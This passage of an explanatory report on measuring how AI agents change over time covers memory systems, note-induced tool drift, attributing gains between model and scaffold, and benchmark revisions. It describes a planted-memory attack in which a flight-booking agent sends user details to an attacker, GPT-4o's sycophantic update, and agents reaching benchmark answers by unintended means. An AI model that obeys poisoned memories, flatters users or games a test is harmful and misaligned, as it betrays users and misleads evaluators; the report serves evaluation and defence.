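| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

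If a fifth of the roughly 680 tasks changed result between two rows, a difference would be significant at the 5% level only if it exceeded about 3.4 points. ReasoningBank's gains over no memory exceed that threshold with all three models. Most of the other gains do not, and neither does the small loss for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with AWM. The other memory methods are also a rough control, because they too add text about past tasks to the context. On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the share of solved tasks from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

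These scores probably understate what the agent could do by the end. It started with an empty memory store and learned as the tasks came in, so each score combines early tasks, when it had few notes, with later ones. If an agent's success rate rises steadily from 40% to 56% over a series of tasks, its average is 48%, and a company that reports this average as the final success rate understates it by 8 points.

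*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores experience as a long list of short items, which can include ready-made code. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One copy of the model does the tasks, another draws lessons from the results, and a third turns the lessons into additions to the list. All three roles use the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the list cannot pick up knowledge from a stronger one.

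On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email, the agent averaged 42.4% without ACE. When Zhang and colleagues filled its context with worked examples from the training tasks, it reached 46.0%. It reached 59.4% with notes that ACE had drawn from the same training tasks, or 57.2% if ACE had no access to the correct answers and relied on signs such as whether the code ran. Most of the gain came from what the notes contained, since a long text about similar tasks added only 3.6 points. The test tasks were new to the agent but came from the same simulated environment as the training tasks, so some of the gain may come from knowledge of that environment that would not help elsewhere.

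Zhang and colleagues also let ACE learn during the test. Their headline result, 59.5%, is for an agent that had already built up notes on the training tasks. An agent that started the test with no notes reached 56.1%, which is the fairer figure for a newly installed system.

The value of memory also depends on the computing budget and the model. On the WebArena shopping tasks, making five attempts and keeping the best raised the score by 3.2 points without memory and by 5.4 with ReasoningBank. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that stored contexts lose some of their value when a weaker model uses notes written with a stronger one. If a vendor moves customers to a cheaper, weaker model, performance may therefore drop more for long-standing users than a test with an empty memory would suggest.

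### How notes lower performance

Memory systems that let a model rewrite all its notes at every step can lose information. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that used an older method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, it had 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7% on AppWorld. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. The researchers call this context collapse. Their method, ACE, avoids it by making small additions and corrections instead of rewriting all the notes.

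Poor feedback causes a different kind of loss. On two financial benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had the agents learn during the test without the correct answers:

| | Classifying items in financial documents | Financial calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE | 67.3% | 78.5% |

When given the correct answers, both methods improved on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals had polluted the notes. A coding agent can often run tests to check its work. An agent that writes advice or sorts documents may get no such signal, so a company should not assume that the agent's notes help.

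Even true notes in an agent's memory can do harm if the agent applies them to the wrong task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios in which an agent has to call a tool for a professional task. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory includes a note that the user likes to skim novels. The agent should check the data thoroughly, but the note may lead it to choose the quick check.

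They ran each scenario under three conditions. The agent had no memories, five or six neutral ones about everyday life, or five or six that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the others in length, format and level of detail. If *P* is the number of important settings in the tool call and *D* the number that switch from their no-memory value to a worse one, the degradation rate is

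*r* = *D* / *P*

averaged over five trials of each scenario. Across eight models, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The difference between the two conditions measures the effect of the bias. The neutral rate is more than the effect of having some memory, because a setting can also switch by chance from one trial to the next.

Similar wording explains part of the effect, since a memory about "quick" reading may prime the model to choose a setting called "quick". When Dabas and colleagues replaced each scenario's biased memories with ones written for a different scenario, the excess over the neutral rate fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its biased rate only from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every biased memory, but on harder cases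 it also removed 39% of the relevant ones.

These rates cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents make such mistakes, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test. The models had not lost any ability, since they chose better settings when the memories were absent. But lost ability and changed propensity make little difference to a user whose agent skips a safety check.

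In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects on questions with no correct answer, such as how to handle a dispute at work. For 422 questions whose answers should not depend on who asks, they compared the model's written reasoning without memory to its reasoning after it was given a short description of the user, such as their age or occupation. A labelling model assigned each reasoning step to a category of values. One of their measures aligns the two sequences of categories in order, allowing a step to be paired with several neighbouring ones, and divides the number of mismatched pairs by the length of the longer sequence. If the steps are "protective, protective, practical" without memory and "protective, personal, personal" with it, the drift is 2/3.

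In the two models used to check the method, major life events caused a lot of drift, while meaningless additions such as extra punctuation caused no significant drift. Personal descriptions clearly affected all four models in the main test, by between 0.35 and 0.98 standard deviations on a related measure. Final answers often remained plausible, although people rated them as less helpful. The experiment placed a description directly before the question, so it did not test whether a real memory system would have retrieved it. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

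### A test with three kinds of memory

An evaluator can measure what an agent's memory contributes by adapting the three conditions that Dabas and colleagues used:

1. Copy the whole system, including its memory, files and test accounts.
2. Switch off writing in the copy, so that one task cannot affect the next.
3. Run the same tasks with the memory full, with it empty, and with neutral text of the same length and format in its place.
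4. Delete the copy.

An agent that needs to take notes during a long task can still do so if the evaluator restores the saved copy before each new task. The evaluator should add the neutral text where the scaffold inserts retrieved notes. If the text were in the store instead, the search might never select it, and the context would be as short as with an empty memory.

Suppose the agent scores 72% with full memory, 61% with neutral text and 64% with none:

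| Contrast | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Full minus empty | +8 points | The total effect of the memory |
| Full minus neutral | +11 points | What the notes contain |
| Neutral minus empty | −3 points | The burden of extra text |

The agent's notes raise its score by 11 points, but their length lowers it by 3, so the company might raise the score further by storing the same lessons in fewer words. If 20% of tasks have different results in the two conditions, a paired test with 80% power needs about 130 tasks to detect an 11-point difference and about 1,700 to detect a 3-point difference.

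Another part of the system can hide the effect of memory. In Tallam's small experiment, the self-description that favoured quick decisions made the assistant equally decisive with and without accumulated memories. Memory had a visible effect only after Tallam restored the original text, which is a reason to test memory again after changing the instructions.

An agent's score with an empty memory may be lower than its entry baseline, because people and tools may have adapted to the memory since January. Staff who once wrote out every step of a software release may now type "do the usual release", and an administrator may have removed the company's coding rules from the instructions because the agent already had them in its notes. Suppose the agent scored 60% in January and scores 72% in July on the requests staff now write, but only 52% on those requests when the evaluator empties its memory.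 The memory now adds 20 points, but the agent's score has risen only 12 points since January. The other 8 points replace information that staff and instructions used to supply. The evaluator can check this by emptying the agent's memory and giving it the same requests written out as they were in January, together with the old instructions.

### Testing one note at a time

Emptying the whole memory cannot show which entry made the difference. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify it, developed for entries that an attacker has planted. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five entries, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that gives the attacker's address for payments. The agent sends the user's details to that address.

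Their method compares two continuations from the same point:

1. Restore the agent, its tools and its surroundings to the state just before an action.
2. Let the agent continue to the end of the task with all its retrieved memories.
3. Restore the same state, have a language model rewrite one memory to remove the suspected harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts, and let the agent continue again.
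4. Record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.

They repeat each pair three times and keep the majority result for each of the four outcomes. The agents they tested retrieved four memories at a time, so examining one decision takes 15 continuations, three original and twelve altered. A task with ten decisions would take 150 continuations.

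The comparison identifies the effect of a memory only if the rewriting changes that memory and nothing else, and the two continuations do not influence each other. The evaluator must also be able to restore the starting state exactly and run both continuations in the same way, which a live website or a shared database can easily prevent. Pan and colleagues discard pairs in which the rewriting did not work properly, so their conclusions apply to the pairs that remain.

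Using the same random seed for both continuations reduces chance differences but cannot remove them, because the model's choices can diverge as soon as its input differs. If an unaltered agent would change its next action in 20% of reruns, at least two of three reruns would still show a change about 10% of the time. Comparing a few reruns of the original with each other would give an estimate of this background rate.

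Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions. If two notes both contain the attacker's address, removing either one leaves the payment unchanged, so the test attributes the payment to neither. The method also counts only harm that disappears when a note is removed. If removing a note makes a successful task fail, the four outcomes do not record that loss, except perhaps as a changed action. A company that wants to know what its agent has learned would need to count both improvements and losses.

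Because so many reruns would be too slow during live use, Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict their results from the information available before each action. On the MPBench benchmark, about 41 per 1,000 retrieved memories caused drift when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, the predictor finds 55% of the harmful ones. It would flag about 119 memories per 1,000, of which about 23 would be harmful. That error rate may be acceptable for a filter that rewrites suspicious memories, but the predictor is too unreliable to establish that a particular memory caused a particular failure.

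The filter worked well against planted attacks. In one test with dormant malicious memories, it cut successful attacks from 77.4% to 3.3% of cases and raised completed tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%. In a separate speed test, it added about 1.5 seconds per task. The experiments did not cover agents whose notes had slowly become outdated or misleading through ordinary work.

### Simulating months of use

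All these tests examine a memory that already exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to find out before release how a system could change over months of use. They propose a sandbox, a closed test environment in which many copies of the system go through long series of simulated sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning and tests each copy's capabilities and propensities.

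The results would map the states that a system can reach and how likely each one is, and would provide training data for a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. Each training example would combine the system's state at one time, the interactions that followed, and its measured abilities and tendencies afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the map more important for harm from ordinary use, because it shows how often normal experience leads to a bad state. They give priority to the forecast when there is a deliberate attacker, because it might raise an alarm while the attack is under way.

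Nobody has yet shown that this works for general-purpose assistants over months of use. The paper argues for a research programme and contains no experiments. It cites an early example of a monitor that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single context. The experiments with ACE and ReasoningBank track agents that learn over a series of tasks, but they use narrow benchmarks and don't forecast how the agents will change.

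Forecasts could fail if tiny differences between copies grow quickly. If two assistants start 0.1 points apart on a test and the gap doubles every week, it reaches 5 points in less than six weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast only to about nine weeks. Random variation in the system's answers does not remove the problem. Users who react to those answers can either steady the system or make it less predictable.

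The map could be incomplete if a system can settle into several stable patterns. Notes that the agent retrieves often may lead it to write more notes of the same kind, so an early habit reinforces itself. If 5% of copies end up in a harmful pattern, a sandbox test with 20 copies has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a test with 60 copies has about a 5% chance. Both figures assume that the simulated users resemble the real ones, but an attacker would look for inputs that ordinary users never produce.

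Context collapse shows how abruptly a memory system can change. Between step 60 and step 61, the agent lost nearly all its notes and its score fell by almost 10 points. A forecast based on its earlier scores would have had little chance of predicting this, but a monitor tracking the length of the notes would have detected it immediately. A single bad rewrite explains the drop, so it does not prove that such systems are chaotic.

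Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building systems that are easier to forecast. A developer could limit how much experience a system accumulates, choose learning methods that make small differences shrink over time, or pause and undo learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. These measures would be voluntary, and they leave open how regulation might require them.

They also reply to several objections. They concede that unpredictable growth and multiple stable patterns may be unavoidable in general-purpose learning systems, and say that only experiments can settle this. To the objection that filtering a system's outputs is enough, they reply that a filter may miss newly acquired abilities or detect them too late. This is plausible, but they have no data on how often it happens. To the objection that developers already use fine-tuning and simulated attacks to explore possible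 behaviour, they reply that these methods ignore what a particular deployed copy has experienced.

The established practice for systems that learn a few well-defined tasks is to test them after every learning step, and some critics prefer that approach. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it impossible when every user's assistant learns separately. Their own proposal would be expensive. Testing 40 simulated copies on 200 tasks each, every week for six months, would take 208,000 task runs. At 50 cents per run, that would cost $104,000, not including the simulated work between tests. Since stored notes can become less useful when the model changes, a developer might have to repeat much of that work with each new release.

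## Attributing a change to its cause

Suppose a company's coding agent solved 40% of its test tasks in January and solves 75% in July, a gain too large to be chance. Between the two tests, the vendor released a new model and rewrote the scaffold. Attributing the gain to the new model means claiming that the July agent would score below 75% if it ran the old model and nothing else changed. An agent with the old model and the new scaffold may never have existed, so the evaluator has to build one or find a substitute.

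A before-and-after comparison uses the January agent as the substitute. This works if three premises hold:

1. Apart from the suspected cause, nothing that affects the score changed.
2. The tasks, computing budget and grader stayed the same.
3. Testing did not alter the system or its surroundings.

### How each premise can fail

A scaffold or a model's weights can also change while the names stay the same. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out which model and scaffold produced the entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Three entries from different dates combined a scaffold called epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The scaffold had probably changed between entries. The weights may have differed too, since some entries omit the date suffix that identifies the model version.

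Developers can revise how a test is scored after they publish results. On BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure information on the web, Anthropic first reported 86.81% for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents and later 86.57%. An improved check had flagged 11 answers that the agents reached by unintended means. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, and the agents got three wrong. For a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, Anthropic marked nine flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. That probably overcorrects, since in the two models' multi-agent runs, the agents still answered 13 of 22 flagged problems correctly on a rerun. The revisions are small, but a comparison between one model's original score and another's revised score partly reflects the change in checking.

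Testing can also affect later results. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that about 42% of the papers had sent benchmark data to the models in a way that allowed OpenAI to train on it, for a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a later version did better because researchers had tested an earlier one. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes how earlier tests can affect later ones without any training. Some commercial websites turn every search query into a permanent page, so agents that search the web during a test leave traces that later agents can find.

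### Running every combination

A swap experiment avoids the January substitute by running old and new components in every combination, on the same tasks and in the same week. For the coding agent, the results might be:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

The model's contribution to the increase from 40% to 75% depends on whether the evaluator changes the model or the scaffold first. If the model changes first, it adds 10 percentage points and the scaffold then adds 25. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 5 points and the model then adds 30.

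The difference between the two answers is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both components are new:

75 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 20 points

Shapley averaging, a method from cooperative game theory, gives each component its average contribution over all possible orders. The model gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the scaffold gets (25 + 5)/2 = 15. Each share equals the component's effect on its own plus half the interaction, so the model's share is 10 + 10 and the scaffold's is 5 + 10.

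With *n* components, let *v*(*A*) be the score when the components in set *A* are new and the rest are old. The share of component *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = the sum, over all sets *A* without *i*, of |*A*|! × (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*A* with *i*) − *v*(*A*))

where |*A*| is the number of components in *A*. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in *A* come before *i*. According to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), this is the only additive division with four properties. The shares add up to the total. A component that never makes a difference gets nothing. Components with identical contributions get equal shares. And if a measure is the sum of two others, so are its shares.

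The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so five components need 32 set-ups. Interactions are also hard to measure because the noise in all four scores adds up. With 100 tasks per set-up and independent scores, the 95% interval for the 20-point interaction runs from about 1 to 39 points. With 1,000 tasks per set-up, it runs from about 14 to 26.

Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give an example with two causes of lung cancer. The risk per 1,000 people is 1 with neither cause, 5 with only the first, 10 with only the second, and 35 with both. The combined risk is higher than the 14 predicted by adding the separate effects, but lower than the 50 predicted by multiplying them (5 times and 10 times the background risk). An evaluator should therefore say whether they measured an interaction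 in percentage points or ratios.

### Studies that vary both model and scaffold

Few studies measure the split directly, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) remarks, although it varies model and scaffold independently itself. A small example appears in Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, which tested two models on BrowseComp with and without a feature that filters search results:

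| | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right gains 28.3 points. The model accounts for 12.0 or 15.0 of those points, depending on whether the model or the filter changes first. Shapley averaging attributes 13.5 points to the model and 14.8 to the filter. The order hardly matters here because the interaction is only 3 points, which may be noise.

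Interactions matter more in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to evaluate one's own work after each step). On a set of questions that require several facts, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.369 to 0.441. Reflection's Shapley share of the change from the small model without it to the large model with it is the average of these two effects, which is exactly zero. The exact zero is luck, because these figures come from single runs. Over ten runs, reflection lowered the small model's score by 0.040. Liu also reports that, within the small model, adding up the components' separate effects explains 92% of the variation between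 set-ups. Interactions between components can therefore be minor within one model even when changing the model reverses a component's effect.

A scaffold can also hide differences between models altogether. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the scaffold performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates. Different models then score the same, and an evaluator who swapped models only inside that scaffold would wrongly conclude that the model made no difference. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) swaps models module by module within the scaffold, which can show where a model contributes. It divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and tests all 16 combinations of running each module on either a fixed small model or the model under test.

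Public leaderboards include many pairings of model and scaffold but lack results for most of the possible ones. Liu and colleagues tested for an interaction between model and scaffold in nine cases where two models had each been run with the same two scaffolds, and six were significant after correction for multiple tests. Two scaffolds, agentless and epam-ai-run, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Because different teams built the entries with different amounts of effort, these comparisons cannot show that the scaffolds caused the differences.

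Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined 22 benchmarks to see how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. They express the reliability of a model ranking as

*R* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*t* + *V*ₘₛ/*s* + *V*ₑ/(*t* × *s*))

Here *V*ₘ is the variance between models that persists across conditions, *V*ₘₜ and *V*ₘₛ measure how much the differences between models vary by task and by scaffold, *V*ₑ is the remaining noise, and *t* and *s* are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds in the test. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except *V*ₘₛ/*s*. If *V*ₘₛ is as large as *V*ₘ, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three. In the real data, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems but 0.148 to 0.841 for the models inside them. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by at most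 0.097. An evaluator who wants to attribute results to the model should therefore add a second and third scaffold before adding more tasks.

### Cause or credit

Shapley averaging gives the new model 20 of the 35 points, yet no swap in the coding example changes the score by 20. In July, going back to the old model would lower the score by 30 points, and going back to the old scaffold instead would lower it by 25. These losses add up to 55, more than the total gain, because each includes the 20 points that require both new components.

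Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that nobody can assign shares to causes that interact. When two bricklayers work side by side on a wall, counting each one's bricks shows how much he contributed. But when one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick cannot show how much of the wall each man built. On this view, the model and the scaffold produced those 20 points together, and crediting half to each is a convention.

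The average can still describe a real effect for a specified population. If half the customers use each scaffold, giving everyone the new model raises the average score by 20 points. But if 90% already use the new scaffold, the same change raises the average by 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10, or 28 points. Shapley's equal weights come from a rule for fair division and match the actual mix of customers only by chance. Lewontin similarly objects to dividing up variance because the result depends on which combinations are common in the population.

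Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues, in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?*, argue that it does not, and that other features of the world can serve whatever purposes people want degrees of causation for. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the everyday view that one factory can be more a cause of a river's pollution than another. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) add that degrees help people select causes and set priorities.

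A company does not have to settle this dispute, because the four scores are enough to answer every practical question about the two components. The average is a reasonable way to divide a bonus between the model team and the scaffold team. However, it poorly predicts what would happen if either team's work were removed, and it can be badly misleading, as with reflection's share of zero in the Llama example. The average equals a component's causal effect in every set-up only when the interaction is zero.

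### Comparing versions during normal use

A company can also compare versions while people are using them. The most direct way is to keep a frozen copy of the January agent running and give it the same sample of incoming tasks as the current agent. A broken website or a week of unusually hard tasks then affects both agents. Like any test copy, the frozen agent needs its own files and accounts.

In a randomised rollout, the company randomly chooses which users get the new version first, so the two groups differ only by chance. This identifies the effect of the whole update on whatever the company measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small A/B test before the release had looked good because users liked the new version. OpenAI had no deployment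 test for sycophancy itself.

The update combined several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. That would be an interaction between the changes, but OpenAI's post describes no test of them in different combinations. Restoring the previous version could show at most that the update as a whole was responsible, and it was not a clean test because OpenAI had rewritten the system prompt the night before.

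If a company introduces an update department by department, it can use difference-in-differences. In this invented example, some departments are still waiting for it:

| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments with the update | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Departments still waiting | 55% | 59% | +4 |

The estimated effect is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update the first group would also have gained 4 points. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the change. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven, as *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) explains in studying Cursor's effect on open-source projects. If the first departments volunteered because they were about to retrain their staff, the estimate will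 include the effect of the retraining. Drawing lots to decide which departments go first prevents this.

Staggered rollouts can also mislead when departments that already have the update serve as controls, because its effect on them may still be growing. Suppose an update adds 5 points immediately and another 5 three months later, as the agent builds up useful notes. If Department A gets it in January and Department B in April, B gains its first 5 points just as A gains its second 5. An evaluator who uses A as the control for B will estimate an effect of zero. Departments that have not yet had the update are a safer control. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) had this problem because it studied people who started using Claude Code at different times between April 2025 and January 2026. Early adopters had been through more model upgrades and had more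 practice, so the study used an estimator designed for effects that vary between groups and over time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applied the staggered design inside one company. It compared how many code changes each developer proposed per month before and after they started using Cursor or Claude Code, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the control for the United States, Great Britain and Canada, where a petition site had introduced an AI writing tool. Both studies measure what people produced with AI, so to measure the system's capability, a company would have to use the agent's score on a fixed test as the outcome.

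If everyone gets the update on the same day, there is no control group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) proposes comparing users of the same version whose usual work benefits from the update to different degrees, such as programmers and novelists. On synthetic data, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect. Real launches are harder to analyze, because an advertising campaign aimed at programmers would look like an improvement in the model.

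### Searching the change log

Bisection finds the change that caused a fault by repeatedly halving the list of possible changes. The evaluator tests the version midway between the last good one and the first bad one, keeps the half that must contain the fault, and repeats. A hundred changes take at most seven tests. The method requires that every intermediate version still runs and that one lasting change caused the fault. Test errors also accumulate. If each result is 95% reliable, all seven are right only about 70% of the time.

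Bisection identifies the change that triggered a fault, which may not be the change that introduced it. For one of the Claude serving faults of 2025, bisection would have identified the removal of an old workaround that had been hiding the underlying error.

OpenAI carried out a broader search in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn changes on or off), reviewed over 100 code changes and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. They also tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards. They found several small problems:

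- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it.
- Performance fell each time a session compacted its context, and a growing share of sessions did so.
- A sampling bug made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

OpenAI's engineers ruled out three possible causes of the complaints: two months of prompt changes, the web search option, and two stray newline characters in the requests. The company concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints. It also noted that users were connecting more tools, which could have worsened their results even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

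The search missed at least one fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security change of 30 September 2025, which reached users the next day, so it cannot explain complaints from before October. Programs that Codex launched no longer ran with the settings they had in the user's own command line, and Fitch reports that they fell back to other behaviour without an error message. The fault appeared only in release builds and on certain set-ups, so an evaluation of the right version on an unaffected machine would have missed it. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. An outsider could trace the fault because the program's code and old releases are public.

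### What outsiders cannot reconstruct

An outside evaluator often has only a score and a model name. Of the 134 leaderboard entries that Liu and colleagues examined, 61 had a single usable model tag. Scores under one model name can vary widely depending on the scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The weights can also change several times while the name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and it concedes that its release notes for the update that made the model more sycophantic gave too little information.

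If the outsider cannot rerun the old model, a cell of the swap table stays empty. Suppose they recorded the January score of 40% and can still run the new model in both scaffolds, where it scores 50% and 75%. Let *x* be the unknown score of the old model in the new scaffold. The model's Shapley share is then

(10 + (75 − *x*))/2

Since *x* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the share could be between −7.5 and 42.5 points. The outsider can still report that the new scaffold adds 25 points to the new model, which is useful to a customer choosing a scaffold today.

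Once the vendor retires the old model, outside evaluators can regrade its saved answers but cannot test it with a new prompt or scaffold. They can partly compensate by also testing an open-weight model on both dates and storing its weights and software. If this reference model rises from 30% to 36% while the product rises from 40% to 75%, changes in the test or the environment probably explain about 6 of the product's 35 points. This method is difference-in-differences with a single control, and it fails if the two systems react differently to the same change. It also cannot separate the model's contribution to the remaining 29 points from the scaffold's.

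### Logs and access that would help

Vendors could restore much of this evidence:

| What the vendor provides | What the evaluator can then do |
|---|---|
| A version code for the weights, instructions, settings, scaffold and serving software with every response | Check whether anything else changed |
| A dated change log showing which users got each change | Search by bisection and find a control group |
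| Old versions that remain available for a fixed period | Rerun the January system in July |
| Separate control over model and scaffold versions | Fill in the whole swap table |
| A code for the type of server that handled each request | Find faults that affect few requests |
| A guarantee that test traffic stays out of training | Keep a test from influencing later versions |

Some of this already exists inside companies. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI upgraded its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. Vendors could give evaluators an arbitrary code for each configuration, which would let them identify responses from the same configuration without seeing the server designs. Old versions are harder to keep available because they occupy expensive chips, and a vendor may have withdrawn one because it was harmful,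 as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Giving a few approved testers access to old versions would be enough for attribution.

Explaining why new weights behave differently requires training records, even when the swap table is complete. In one case of changed propensity, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Responses in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. If the models had picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread evenly. A training reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions,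 which suggests that it had spread beyond them.

An outsider could have counted how often the model mentioned goblins but had no access to the reward. The most direct test would be to train the same model again with only that reward removed, which would be very expensive. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models mention goblins less often, the drop alone won't show which measure worked.

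## Comparing results when the test has changed

A swap experiment can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new scaffold only if every set-up is run on the same test. But test maintainers correct faulty tasks, drop tasks whose answers have leaked, revise the grading, and add harder tasks once systems solve nearly all the old ones. A company may therefore have a January score from one version of a test and a July score from another.

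### Faulty tasks

Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have a grader that rejects every correct answer, and an agent solves two thirds of the other 90. It scores 60%. If the maintainers fix those 10 graders, and the 10 tasks are as hard as the rest, the same agent scores 67%.

Real benchmarks have had faults on this scale. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that wrote correct code for every task might score only 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

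Epoch AI revised its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025 and has 43 in the corrected version. The best score at launch was about 5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The corrections can't explain a gap that large, because even if 42% of Tier 4 had been faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved all those problems without getting credit, its score would have been only about 47%. But a gain of 5 points between the two versions could come entirely from the corrections.

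### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon shows in more detail how a test can change, because METR has published its revisions along with the old values. The horizon is expressed in human working time, not in how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a later note on its statistics describe the procedure:

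1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

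The curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness. The fit chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task from a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so that one large family doesn't dominate the result. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

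The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. These values imply a *β* of about 0.585, so the model should complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

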